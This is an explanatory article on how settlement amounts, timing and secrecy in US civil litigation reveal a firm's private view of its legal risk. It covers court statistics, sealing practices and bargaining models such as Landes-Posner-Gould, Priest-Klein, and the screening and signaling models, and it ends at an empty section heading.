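# What settlements reveal about how firms privately rate their legal risks

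## How lawsuits end and what outsiders can see

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal dispute, usually in return for money, without a decision by a judge or jury. Companies settle far more claims than they take to trial. They bargain in private, often after their lawyers have studied evidence that the public has not seen. Investors, regulators, rivals and later claimants therefore tend to treat the amount as a clue to what the company believes about the claim. They see a large payment as an admission of fault and a small one as the price of ending a nuisance suit.

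The company's private beliefs can concern its legal risk, which is its own estimate of how likely it is to lose and what losing would cost, or its hidden hazards, which are dangers in its products or conduct that it knows about and outsiders do not. Either can exist without the other. A firm that a rival accuses of copying software may have nothing to hide, since both sides have the code, but still face an even chance of losing because the law is unsettled. A manufacturer may know that a part fails but face almost no legal risk because nobody has yet connected the injuries to the part.

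Most research on what settlements reveal comes from the United States, and it depends heavily on how American lawsuits proceed and which parts of them the public can see.

### The stages of a claim

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's guide, describes this step and the later ones. Anyone can normally read the complaint, but it gives only the plaintiff's account, usually written before the plaintiff has seen the defendant's files.

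The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the case should end before anyone looks at the evidence, perhaps because the court has no jurisdiction or because the alleged conduct would not break any law. If the judge denies the motion, it means that the allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to continue. The judge has not decided whether they are true.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and identify witnesses, and lawyers question those witnesses under oath. A plaintiff's lawyer may then read the company's internal test reports and emails for the first time. The public generally cannot read them. If both sides agree on a protective order that bars the plaintiff's lawyers from sharing the material, judges readily sign it.

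After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no important fact is in dispute and the law favors the side asking. In a suit on behalf of many people, the judge must also decide whether a few named plaintiffs may represent everyone with the same grievance, a step called class certification. Certification can turn a claim worth a few hundred dollars into one worth hundreds of millions without changing the evidence of wrongdoing. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The loser can then appeal, and the appeals court may overturn the verdict.

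The parties can settle at any point, including before a suit begins and after a verdict. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) cites earlier research which found that cases often settle shortly after a judge denies a motion to dismiss or a motion for summary judgment, since the denial gives both sides new information about the strength of the claim. Outsiders can read that ruling too, so some of the information that affects the settlement amount is already public.

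Theodore Eisenberg traced the outcomes of some 1,670 federal employment discrimination cases from 1988 to 2003. Judges dismissed 19% of them, half settled early, 18% ended when the plaintiff lost on summary judgment, 8% settled late, and 6% reached trial, where plaintiffs won about a third of the cases. The late settlements came from only 229 cases that had survived all earlier attempts to end them. A firm that settles one of these cases is in a very different position from one that settles in the first few months, even if both pay the same amount.

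### How many cases settle

The federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. The share was 4.3% in 1990 and 1.1% in 2010, according to U.S. Courts' historical table, *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The 2025 rate should be read with caution because 162,125 of the closed cases fall into a single category of personal-injury suits, but without that category the rate is still only about 0.6%. In the largest group of health-care and drug injury suits, one of 13,617 cases went to trial.

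A lawsuit that ends without a trial has not necessarily settled. The judge may dismiss or transfer it, the defendant may never appear and lose by default, or the plaintiff may give up. Some early studies ignored these outcomes and counted settlements by subtracting trials from filings. Alexander and colleagues trace the often-repeated claim that 95% of cases settle to those studies.

To get a better count of settlements, Alexander and colleagues trained a language model on 11 million docket entries (a docket is the court's running list of filings and orders in a case) and used it to classify 346,916 federal cases filed in 2016 and 2017. Voluntary dismissals, in which the plaintiff withdraws the suit, were hard to classify because the plaintiff may have given up or may have been paid to settle. Some dockets contain clues, such as a "joint" or "agreed" motion, or a dismissal "with prejudice",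 which bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again, but many do not.

A separate source gets around the problem. Contingency-fee lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx, who earn a share of what the client recovers, must file a confidential statement when a claim ends, marking it as settled, abandoned or decided by a court. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, obtained 292,689 of these statements for 2004 to 2013. The share of cases that "settle" depends on which of these definitions and records one picks:

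| What counts as settled | Which cases | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that did not reach trial | Federal, closed in the year to September 2025 | 99.6% | U.S. Courts |
| Docket shows signs of mutual agreement | Federal, filed 2016–2017 | 30% | Alexander and colleagues |
| Same, plus voluntary dismissals with no such signs | Federal, filed 2016–2017 | 57% | Alexander and colleagues |
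| Same, plus cases that only the courts' own database codes as ended by the parties | Federal, filed 2016–2017 | 63% | Alexander and colleagues |
| Lawyer reported a settlement | New York injury and property claims, 2004–2013 | 84% | Helland and colleagues |
| Same, leaving out abandoned claims | New York injury and property claims, 2004–2013 | 98.5% | Helland and colleagues |

The 30% figure is almost certainly too low for federal cases, since some courts require the parties to file a voluntary dismissal after they settle. The 57% and 63% figures include an unknown number of cases that plaintiffs dropped without being paid. In the New York statements, lawyers reported about fifteen settlements for every abandonment among claims that had become lawsuits, so most unexplained withdrawals in cases like these probably involved a payment. That ratio may not hold for other disputes, because lawyers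 working for a share of the recovery turn away weak claims at the start.

These averages also combine types of case with very different outcomes. Among federal cases with a single recorded ending, the parties themselves resolved 75% to 80% of copyright, consumer credit and wage-and-hour suits, but about 15% or fewer of prisoners' suits over prison conditions. Settlement is therefore the usual ending for a copyright case, so the fact that one settled is weak evidence about its merits.

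### What becomes public

Suppose a customer sues a company over an injury and the two sides settle. According to U.S. Courts, an outsider can read the complaint and nearly all the related filings through PACER, the federal courts' online record system. The last entry may be one line recording a dismissal. The settlement agreement is a private contract, and defendants commonly ask for a clause that keeps its terms confidential. Some agreements also bar the plaintiff from revealing that a settlement exists.

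Judges seldom have the settlement agreement, although people often blame them for this secrecy. *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, 2004), a report from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found a sealed settlement agreement on file in 1,270 of 288,846 federal cases, less than half of one percent. The number is so small mainly because parties usually do not file the agreement at all, according to the report. Even where the court had sealed an agreement, the complaint stayed open in 97% of cases, and typically only the amount was missing from the record (Reagan, *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements*).

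Claims that settle before anyone sues are common and leave no court record. Lawyers in the New York data closed almost half of their claims without filing a lawsuit. Settlement amounts are also hard for outsiders to learn in bulk. To get the New York data, Helland and colleagues needed an order from the presiding judge of the appeals court, and the order strictly limited what they could publish.

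The evidence in a case can also be hidden from the public. A company's internal documents become part of the court file mainly when a party attaches them to a motion, and the company can then ask the judge to seal them. In most federal circuits, the company is supposed to show a compelling interest in secrecy, and the judge is supposed to explain the decision. *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026) compared that standard with practice in more than 2 million federal civil cases. Judges granted at least 90% of the requests, and a brief on the study from Stanford Law School (2026) adds that usually nobody opposes them. About 10% of cases that reached summary judgment had at least one sealed document, according to the blog summary *Court-Sealed Documents* (2026). Nora Freeman Engstrom has since asked the committee that drafts the federal rules for a uniform standard. For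 anyone trying to detect hidden hazards, sealed documents matter more than secret settlement amounts, because an internal test report would show whether a hazard exists, while a settlement amount can only suggest it.

Class actions are much more open. The people whose claims the deal would extinguish are mostly absent, so a judge has to review and approve it, and class members can object. The total, the formula for sharing it and the lawyers' fees normally go on the record. ACC Docket's *Federal Courts Bring Renewed Scrutiny to Requests to Seal Documents* describes a case in which the parties agreed on $30 million, of which only $14 million was to go to class members. Several members objected without being able to see numerous sealed filings. The trial judge approved the deal anyway, and on appeal the Sixth Circuit sharply criticized the sealing. Outsiders knew the exact price but could not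 check whether it was a good one. The $30 million is closer to what the defendant paid to end the case, while the $14 million is closer to what the claimants got for giving up their claims.

When a company settles with a government agency, the terms usually become public. If the agency has gone to court, the result may be a consent decree, a negotiated order that a judge enters and can later enforce. Agencies also issue their own orders, and the Federal Trade Commission publishes its orders together with the complaint. The public learns of any penalty, what the company must do differently, and the agency's account of the conduct, though the company typically settles without admitting it.

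### What one amount mixes together

Even when the settlement amount is public, it reflects at least four quantities that an outsider would have to separate. The first two, which make up legal risk, are the firm's estimates of how likely it is to lose and how much it would lose. The trial value of the claim is the probability that the plaintiff wins multiplied by the expected award. A party's stakes are everything it could gain or lose from a judgment. For the firm, these may go beyond the award, since a defeat could invite other suits or frighten customers.

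Settlement amounts also reflect the cost of litigation, so a firm that expects to win may still settle if winning would cost more. Or a firm may settle to keep discovery from exposing harm that the plaintiff doesn't know about.

An invented example shows how these combine. A heater company and a toy company each settle an injury claim for $2 million, the most each was willing to pay. The heater company knows of no defect. It thinks it has a 5% chance of losing a $10 million award, a trial value of $500,000, and the remaining $1.5 million is what its lawyers expect to spend taking the case through trial. The toy company thinks it has a 15% chance of losing and that the likely award is $4 million, a trial value of $600,000. Its defense would cost another $400,000. It pays the remaining $1 million to keep a set of failed safety tests out of the plaintiff's hands.

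An outsider who somehow knew the likely awards and considered only trial value would estimate each company's chance of losing by dividing the payment by the award. The result would be 20% for the heater company, four times its actual estimate, and 50% for the toy company, more than three times its actual estimate. The outsider could not infer the failed tests from either figure. In practice, this method could instead give a figure below the firm's own estimate, because firms rarely pay the most they would be willing to. Both sides prefer any sum in the settlement range to going to trial, and bargaining determines which sum they agree on.

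Rule 408 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops a party from using a compromise or a settlement offer as an admission of fault, as Alexander and colleagues note.

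## What a settlement amount implies when the two sides predict the trial differently

An outsider who divided the heater company's payment by the likely award got a probability four times too high. A better estimate requires a theory of which amounts each side would accept. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould supplied one in the early 1970s. Landes's *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (1974) starts with criminal cases, where a prosecutor and a defendant bargain over a sentence, and extends the argument to civil suits in an appendix. Posner's *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973) gives the civil version in the form most later work uses. In this differing-predictions model, each side compares the payment on offer with its own forecast of the trial, and cases reach trial because the forecasts differ.

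### The range both sides would accept

Let J be the award if the plaintiff wins. The firm thinks the plaintiff will win with probability p_d, and the plaintiff thinks the probability is p_p. A trial would cost the firm c_d more than settling and the plaintiff c_p more. For now, suppose each side cares only about its expected gain or loss.

If the firm goes to trial, it expects to pay p_d·J to the plaintiff and c_d to its lawyers and experts. The most it will pay to settle is therefore

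p_d·J + c_d

The plaintiff expects to collect p_p·J at trial and to spend c_p getting it. The least the plaintiff will accept is

p_p·J − c_p

The settlement range runs from the plaintiff's minimum to the firm's maximum. It exists only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum, which rearranges to

p_p − p_d ≤ (c_p + c_d) / J

Under the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, a case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the firm's estimate of that chance by more than the two sides' combined trial costs as a share of the award.

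If the award would be $100 million and a trial would cost each side $10 million, the two sides can disagree by up to 20 percentage points about the plaintiff's chance of winning and still settle. A firm that puts that chance at 30% will pay up to $40 million. A plaintiff who puts it at 45% will accept $35 million or more, so they settle somewhere between $35 million and $40 million. A plaintiff who puts it at 60% wants at least $50 million, so the case goes to trial. If the firm rates the plaintiff's chance higher than the plaintiff does, there is always an amount that suits both.

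Posner also concluded that when both sides have the same award at stake, raising it makes trial more likely, because a larger J multiplies their disagreement while the costs stay the same. With an award of 300 and the same costs, the sides could settle only if their predictions differed by less than 7 points, so the plaintiff who predicts 45% and the firm that predicts 30% would go to trial.

### Working back from the payment

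An outsider sees only the amount, S. Since the firm agreed to pay it, S was no more than the firm's maximum, and so

p_d ≥ (S − c_d) / J

If a firm settles for 30 when the award would be 100 and its defense costs 10, it must have put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 20% or more. This is only a lower bound, because a firm that thought it had an 80% chance of losing would have paid up to 90 and would gladly have settled for 30.

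The plaintiff's agreement also sets a limit, but on the plaintiff's estimate of the odds. A plaintiff who accepts 30 must have put the chance of winning at no more than (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. An investor who fears that the firm is in serious trouble wants an upper limit on the firm's estimate, which the payment can't provide.

A refused demand can. If the plaintiff's final demand was D and the firm chose trial instead, then

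p_d < (D − c_d) / J

A firm that refuses to pay 45 must think the plaintiff's chance is below 35%. If the same firm had been willing to pay 30, its estimate lies between 20% and 35%. This holds only if the demand is final, since a firm may turn down 45 in March because it expects to pay 35 in June. A manufacturer facing a thousand similar claims may also fight one it expects to lose, to discourage the rest, and then the 35% ceiling is too low. In any case, outsiders rarely see refused demands.

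The floor has a weakness too, because the outsider has to guess everything in the formula except S. Weeks of damaging testimony would hurt the firm whoever wins, so that harm belongs with the defense costs. If avoiding it is worth another 15 to the firm, the firm's maximum rises by 15 and the floor falls from 20% to 5%. A bad precedent hurts the firm only if it loses, so that harm belongs with the award. If a defeat would bring 15 of further claims, the floor is 20/115, or about 17%.

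The award matters at least as much. If we leave out the 15 and the outsider knows the likely award only to within a factor of two in either direction, the floor is 40% with an award of 50 and 10% with an award of 200. Even this range is too narrow because, as Posner notes, the parties' spending depends on what is at stake. A firm that faces an award of 200 might spend 20 on its defense, which would lower the floor to 5%.

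An outsider can learn something from the timing of a settlement. Daughety and Reinganum (2012) point out in *Settlement*, a survey of bargaining models, that only the costs a settlement would still save belong in the formula. A firm that pays 30 on the eve of trial, with 2 left to spend, must put the plaintiff's chance at 28% or more. If it paid 30 in the first month, with 10 left to spend, the minimum would be 20%. A late payment is therefore stronger evidence of legal risk than an early payment of the same size, and the date is usually on the public docket even when the amount is not.

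### Splitting the difference

Analysts often want a single figure for p instead of a floor, and they can get one by adding assumptions. Suppose both sides agree on the probability, so that p_d and p_p are the same number p. The settlement range then runs from pJ − c_p to pJ + c_d, and its midpoint is

S = pJ + (c_d − c_p) / 2

If both sides' trial costs are equal, the payment equals the trial value, so a settlement of 30 on an award of 100 means p is 30%. Otherwise, the side with lower trial costs gets a better settlement. If the plaintiff would spend only 4 against the firm's 10, the same settlement includes an extra 3, and p is 27%.

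The formula depends on several assumptions. Both sides must agree on p and know the award and each other's costs. They must care only about average outcomes and each pay their own lawyers. The plaintiff must be willing to go to trial, which requires a trial value greater than the plaintiff's own costs. The two must also split the savings from avoiding trial equally. The equal split comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 listed properties that a reasonable bargain should have, including that it wastes nothing and treats identical bargainers identically. In this setting, only an equal split satisfies all of them.

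Real bargainers may not split the saved trial costs evenly. In an example from Daughety and Reinganum, an inventor sues a manufacturer for copying a tool. Both sides put the chance of liability at 50%, damages are 100, and a trial would cost each of them 10. If the inventor can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand, she asks for 60 and gets it. If the manufacturer makes the single offer, it offers 40 and she accepts. An analyst who applied the midpoint formula would estimate the chance of liability at 60% in the first case and 40% in the second, though both sides put it at 50% in each.

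That error is at least limited. As long as the two sides share one p, the payment can differ from the trial value by no more than one side's costs, and a settlement of 30 puts p between 20% and 40%. The more serious trouble starts when the predictions differ. Splitting the range equally then gives

S = J·(p_d + p_p) / 2 + (c_d − c_p) / 2

so the payment depends on the average of the two estimates. A settlement of 30 fits a firm at 20% facing a plaintiff at 40%. It also fits a firm at 45% facing a plaintiff at 15%. The second firm expects to lose almost half the time and pays no more than the first, because the plaintiff has underrated the claim.

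### Large payments for weak claims

So far the firm and the plaintiff have had the same amount at stake, but often they don't. A doctor who loses a malpractice trial, for example, also loses some reputation. Suppose the plaintiff stands to win 100, but a defeat would cost the firm 300 because the verdict would bring two more claims of the same size. Both sides put the plaintiff's chance at 15%. The firm will pay up to 55 and the plaintiff will accept as little as 5, so the midpoint is 30. An outsider who thought only 100 was at stake would infer from that payment a 30% chance of losing, twice what both sides predicted. Posner's model also implies that raising the defendant's stakes alone makes trial less likely, because it raises the most the defendant will pay without changing the least the plaintiff will accept.

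Dislike of risk has a similar effect. Landes showed that when both sides agree on the probability and neither enjoys gambling, they will always prefer a settlement, because a trial is a gamble that also costs money. Suppose the owners of a firm worth 120 would find each halving of their wealth equally painful, a common way to model risk aversion. They think they have a 10% chance of having to pay a 100 award, and a trial would cost them 10. If they cared only about the average outcome, they would pay at most 20 to settle. Because a defeat would leave them with only 10, they will pay up to about 33. If they settle for 30, the formula gives a floor of 20% for their estimated chance of losing, which is double their real estimate. The effect is probably small for a large public company whose shareholders own many other stocks, though its managers may be more cautious than the shareholders if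 their jobs depend on the case.

A shortage of cash can raise or lower the settlement. Landes notes that a pending suit may make it harder for a defendant to sell assets or raise money, so a company about to borrow or to sell a division may pay well over the trial value to end the suit. Posner points out that an accident can leave the victim in urgent need of money, and that victims can rarely borrow against a claim beyond the cost of pursuing it. Suppose a victim has an even chance of winning 100 in three years, and needs money badly enough to discount the future at 20% a year. The award is worth about 58 to the victim today, and a settlement of 19 is better than a trial. A firm that privately agrees the claim is an even bet can then settle it for about a fifth of the award.

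Defense costs made up most of the heater company's payment, and avoiding them can justify a payment even when the claim is worthless. If the defense would cost 10, a settlement of 8 gives a floor below zero, so an outsider learns nothing about p. Lawyers call the part of a payment made to avoid defense costs its nuisance value.

A plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning 100, who must spend 10 to get to a verdict, would lose 5 on average by going to trial. A firm that knows this can ignore the suit. Daughety and Reinganum call the plaintiff's threat credible only if the plaintiff would be better off carrying it out than backing down. If the same plaintiff could get to a verdict for 3, the trial would be worth 2 on average, the threat would be credible, and the settlement range would run from 2 to 15. An outsider can therefore learn least from the payment in suits that are cheap to bring and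 expensive to defend.

### Which disputes reach trial

The plaintiffs' win rate in similar trials is a good estimate of a settling firm's chance of losing only if tried cases resemble settled ones. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that they don't, an effect lawyers and economists now call trial selection. If plaintiffs win 40% of similar trials, a firm that settled did not necessarily face about a 40% chance of losing.

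Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to its facts. In a negligence suit, the position might measure how far the firm's precautions fell short. The legal standard is a point on the line, and the court finds for the plaintiff in every dispute at or beyond that point. The verdict involves no chance, so the only uncertainty comes from what the parties don't know.

Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate the position of their dispute. Each estimate has an error that follows a bell curve centered on zero, and the two errors are independent. Each side uses its estimate to calculate the probability that the dispute's true position lies beyond the standard.

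*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives an example. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard, so the plaintiff expects to win half the time. The firm's estimate is one standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical error) more favorable to the firm, so the firm gives the plaintiff a 16% chance, 34 points lower. If both estimates shift two standard deviations in the firm's favor, the plaintiff sees a 2.2% chance of winning and the firm sees 0.1%. The two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but their probabilities are now only 2 points apart. If a trial costs the two sides a combined 20% of the award, the close dispute goes to trial and the lopsided one settles.

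Close cases therefore reach trial more often than clear ones. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, they disagree enough to go to trial only over disputes closer to the standard. A very narrow band around the standard contains about as many disputes on one side as on the other, whatever the overall mix. Plaintiffs then win about half of all trials, even if they would have won 10% or 90% of all disputes if every one had been tried.

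The article is famous for this 50% prediction, which people often quote without its conditions. It assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. If the firm has more to lose, it will settle more of the cases it might lose, and plaintiffs will win less than half of those that remain. The prediction also describes a limit that courts approach as the parties' errors shrink toward zero and trials disappear. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to that limit because only about 1% of cases reached trial, and they assumed the other 99% settled. But counts of dismissals and summary judgments show that many of those cases didn't settle. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds, and the rate in many other countries at 20% or lower.

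Priest and Klein also overestimated how much the parties save by settling. They estimated the saving at a third of the award because a plaintiff's lawyer typically takes a third. But under a simple contingent fee, the lawyer takes a third of a settlement too, so the fee gives the plaintiff no reason to avoid trial.

*The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) identified six claims in Priest and Klein's 1984 article, which other writers had often tested as a single "Priest-Klein hypothesis," and gave the first formal proofs. Four of the six hold in the original model and under broader assumptions.

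| Hypothesis | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trial Selection | Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes | Proved; also holds in nearly all other models, and most data support it |
| Fifty-Percent Limit | With equal stakes, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as predictions become more accurate | Proved, but real courts are probably far from the limit |
| Asymmetric Stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved for the limit; the evidence is weak |
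| Irrelevance of Dispute Distribution | The mix of disputes does not affect the win rate at trial | Proved for the limit only |
| Fifty-Percent Bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if predictions are very accurate, otherwise only sometimes |
| No Inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or about judges | False under plausible assumptions |

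For an outsider studying a settlement, the Trial Selection and No Inferences rows matter most. Researchers can rarely test trial selection directly, because they would need to know how settled cases would have come out. Klerman could test it with private criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, because for a time judges there disregarded settlements and took jury verdicts anyway. Juries convicted 82% of the defendants who had not settled and 37% of those who had. Modern malpractice claims show the opposite pattern, in which defendants tended to settle strong claims and take weak ones to trial. When Studdert and Mello had experts review claim files, 10% of the claims that involved a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not.

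Since the bias can run in either direction, an outsider can't apply a standard correction to verdicts. The bias may not always be large. Using the New York lawyers' closing statements, Helland, Klerman and Lee found that the average trial outcome, counting losses as zero, nearly matched the average settlement. A plaintiff's temperament, as well as the merits, can affect whether a case goes to trial. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) assumes that individuals vary more than corporations in how burdensome they find litigation. Those who find it least burdensome should hold out for trial, even with poor claims. In more than 200,000 federal suits, cases brought by individuals went to trial more often, and the plaintiffs won less often.

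Under the No Inferences hypothesis, trial selection makes verdicts useless as evidence about the underlying claims. Siegelman and Donohue reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession sue on weaker discrimination claims because they have trouble finding other work. If the hypothesis were true, plaintiffs would have won as often in recessions as in good years, but they won less often. Changes in win rates over time can therefore reveal changes in the underlying claims, even where the level is misleading.

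### When an acceptable deal fails

Priest and Klein assume that the two sides settle whenever some amount would suit them both. Posner made the same assumption explicitly. He wrote that a case can settle only if the plaintiff's minimum is below the defendant's maximum, and that this does not guarantee a deal, but he assumed that talks rarely fail over the price. Landes likewise recognized that haggling could cost enough to prevent a deal, but set the possibility aside.

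Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite gave a well-known reason for doubt in 1983. They showed that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, often no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money. Each side shades its offer to get a better price, so they sometimes fail to agree. Lee and Klerman reply that the theorem applies to unrelated valuations. In Priest and Klein's model, both sides estimate the same facts, so their valuations move together. Other theorists have shown that a procedure that achieves every worthwhile deal can exist in that case, although it may need a third party who breaks even on average.

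The reply resolves the contradiction in the model, but it doesn't show that lawyers trading offers by phone use any such procedure, and they almost certainly don't. This objection does less damage to the outsider's bounds than to the theory of trials, because the bounds don't depend on how well the bargaining works. The floor on p_d requires only that the firm preferred paying S to going to trial, and the ceiling requires only that it preferred trial to paying D. A trial, however, no longer proves that the two sides' predictions were far apart, since they may have agreed about the case and failed to agree on a price.

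Game theorists object, more basically, that two well-advised parties should not go on disagreeing. If each side is sure of winning, at least one is wrong, and Daughety and Reinganum argue that a rational party would treat the other's confidence as evidence and revise its own estimate. They borrow an example in which one person gives the Republican a 5/8 chance of winning an election and another gives the Democrat a 3/4 chance. A third person can offer each of them a bet that looks fair or better, and collect about $3 whoever wins. If the two knew of each other's views and still took the bets, they would together be certain to lose that money.

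Lee and Klerman avoid the problem by assuming that both sides start with the same beliefs about disputes in general, and that each then forms its own imprecise estimate of the case at hand. The two sides disagree because they have different information. If they shared their estimates honestly, they could agree on the odds and settle every case. But a firm that puts the plaintiff's chance at 40% has no reason to admit it to a plaintiff who thinks it is 15%.

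## What private information does to the terms and timing of a deal

In the private-information model, one side knows something about the case that the other does not, and both sides know this. When a firm hides a weak defense, for example, the plaintiff may know that some firms in its position would almost surely lose and others would almost surely win, but not know which kind she is suing. This is different from an honest disagreement about the odds.

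Most settlement models reduce the bargaining to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Daughety and Reinganum justify this in *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement-Bargaining Models* (2014) by arguing that a trial date acts as a deadline, so one side has to make the last offer. The results depend on which side that is. In the screening model Lucian Bebchuk published in 1984, the side without the private information makes the offer, while in the signaling model Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published in 1986, the informed side does. Both models assume that the firm can't prove its position during the talks, so a plaintiff who wants proof has to go to trial.

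### One demand for every firm

Suppose only the firm knows p, the probability that the plaintiff would win. The plaintiff knows only that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The award would be 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. The firm will pay any demand up to 100p + 10, so it would pay a demand of 50 if p is 0.4 or more.

The plaintiff can do better by asking for more. If she raises her demand by 1, she collects 1 more from each firm that still settles, but another 1% of firms choose trial. Each of those firms would have paid at most 100p + 10, and a trial is worth 100p − 10 to her, so she loses 20 on each. Averaged over all firms, the loss is 0.2, so raising the demand benefits her as long as more than 20% of firms still accept. Her best demand is therefore 90, which firms with p above 0.8 accept.

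In symbols, if firms with p above q settle, her average return is

(1 − q)(100q + 10) + 50q² − 10q

which is largest at q = 0.8. It comes to 42, compared with 40 if she took every case to trial.

The firms that settle have an average p of 0.9, and the firms that go to trial have an average p of 0.4. Yet a firm that is certain to lose and a firm with a 20% chance of winning both pay 90 to settle. Firms with different private risks accept the same terms, which is called pooling. An outsider who knows the award and the costs can use the formula (S − c_d)/J to tell that a settling firm's p is at least 0.8, but can't rank the firms above that floor.

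The plaintiff's demand also depends on trial costs, but it does not always fall as they rise. If a trial cost each side 20, she would demand 80, and the firms that paid would have an average p of 0.8. At 30 each, the same calculation gives a demand of 70, but the firms that refused would have an average p of only 0.2. No plaintiff would spend 30 on a trial with an expected award of 20, so the firms would know she was bluffing. To make her threat credible, she has to demand 90 again, so that enough firms with bad cases refuse. Barry Nalebuff showed in 1987 that this need for a credible threat can reverse the usual predictions. In this example, the firms that pay 90 have an average p of 0.9 when trials cost each side 10, and 0.8 when they cost each side 30.

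Sometimes the plaintiff is the informed side, for example because only she knows how badly she was hurt. Then the firm makes the offer, plaintiffs with small injuries accept it, and those with serious ones go to trial.

### Offers that give the firm away

The firm could instead make the offer, with the same numbers. If the plaintiff accepted every offer, every firm would claim to have a strong defense and offer almost nothing, so she refuses low offers more often than high ones. *Judgment-Contingent Commitments* (Lavie and Tabbach, 2020) gives the formula for this case. A firm offers 100p − 10, which is what a trial would be worth to the plaintiff, and she accepts with probability e^(−5(1−p)).

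| Firm's p | Plaintiff makes the demand | Firm makes the offer | Chance the plaintiff accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Pays 90 | 90 | 100% |
| 0.9 | Pays 90 | 80 | 61% |
| 0.8 | Pays 90, but only just | 70 | 37% |
| 0.5 | Goes to trial | 40 | 8% |
| 0.3 | Goes to trial | 20 | 3% |

If the firm at 0.9 offers 40, as a firm at 0.5 would, it will probably end up at trial, and its average cost is about 95. If it offers 80, its average cost is about 88. Every firm in the table pays less on average when its offer matches its true risk, so each level of risk leads to a different offer, which economists call full revelation. Anyone who sees a settlement of 70 and knows the set-up can calculate that p is 0.8.

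In this model the plaintiff sometimes refuses an offer she knows is fair and goes to trial, even though she has worked out exactly the firm's chance of losing, p. If she always accepted such offers, other firms would bluff by offering too little.

Offers do not fully reveal p near the bottom of the range. Against a firm with p below 0.1, a trial would cost the plaintiff more than it would bring in, so the firm offers nothing. Firms with p slightly above 0.1 then offer nothing too. Lavie and Tabbach show that firms with higher p keep joining this group until the plaintiff would just break even by taking the whole group to trial. With these numbers, all firms with p below 0.2 offer nothing.

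Careful and careless firms can also pool at a substantial settlement amount. In Hylton (2000), *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, the firm knows whether it took proper care, the plaintiff doesn't, and courts sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that 30% of the firms behind a type of injury were careless, and that courts hold careless firms liable 80% of the time and careful ones 20%. With an award of 100 and trial costs of 10 for each side, the plaintiff expects to win 38 at trial before costs, so she will accept 28. Both types of firm will pay that, because a trial would cost the careful firm 30 on average and the careless firm 90. Every case settles, and nobody can tell from the payment which firms were careless. If the award were 200, the plaintiff would want 66, but the careful firm would refuse because it would expect a trial to cost only 50. Some cases would then go to trial.

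Pooling is most likely when the award is small compared with the cost of a trial, which is also when a careful firm can settle most cheaply.

A plaintiff's arrangement with a lender can also keep private information out of the settlement terms. Daughety and Reinganum describe a plaintiff who borrows against her claim and repays the lender only out of what she wins. If the repayment is large enough, she keeps nothing after a trial whether her injury was small or severe, so she has no reason to hold out for more when her claim is strong. All such plaintiffs make the same demand, equal to the average expected award plus the firm's trial costs, and the firm accepts.

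A firm with a strong defense can also try to separate itself by promising to multiply the award if the plaintiff refuses its offer and wins, a strategy Lavie and Tabbach consider. A firm with p of 0.05 could safely promise to double an award of 100, but a firm with p of 0.5 would take a large risk by doing the same. Lavie and Tabbach see something similar in consumer contracts. AT&T and Verizon wrote arbitration clauses that were relatively generous to customers, and some such clauses commit the company to pay the customer's legal fees, or twice the fees, if the customer wins. Companies may have reasons other than signaling for these clauses, such as making courts more willing to enforce them.

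### What each audience learns

Daughety and Reinganum sort the people who might learn from a case into three groups. The immediate parties are the two sides, their lawyers, any lenders and the court. Related parties are people who might sue the same firm, including some who don't yet know it harmed them. Distant parties are everyone else, such as journalists, scholars and people in unrelated suits.

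With screening, even the plaintiff who receives the 90 learns only that the firm's p was above 0.8. An outsider who knows the set-up can infer the same from the fact that the case settled, so a clause hiding the amount conceals little. The exact p comes out only if bargaining fails and the case goes to trial.

With signaling, the plaintiff learns the firm's p from the offer before she decides whether to accept it. Outsiders can learn p too, but only if they see the amount. If the agreement keeps the amount secret, they know only that the case settled. They can still raise their estimate of p somewhat, because firms with a high p settle more often.

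The rule that keeps settlement offers out of evidence affects what the parties learn from each other. In an earlier model by Daughety and Reinganum, a judge who was unsure of the plaintiff's injury could see the plaintiff's settlement demand. Plaintiffs were then more tempted to exaggerate, because their demands could influence the judge as well as the firm. When the judge had little other evidence, every plaintiff made the same high demand, the firm learned nothing from it, and every case went to trial.

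In practice, outsiders rarely know who made the final offer, so they can't be sure which of these readings applies. In the example, a payment of 90 means that p is anywhere from 0.8 to 1 if the plaintiff made the offer, but exactly 1 if the firm did.

### Why any win rate at trial is possible

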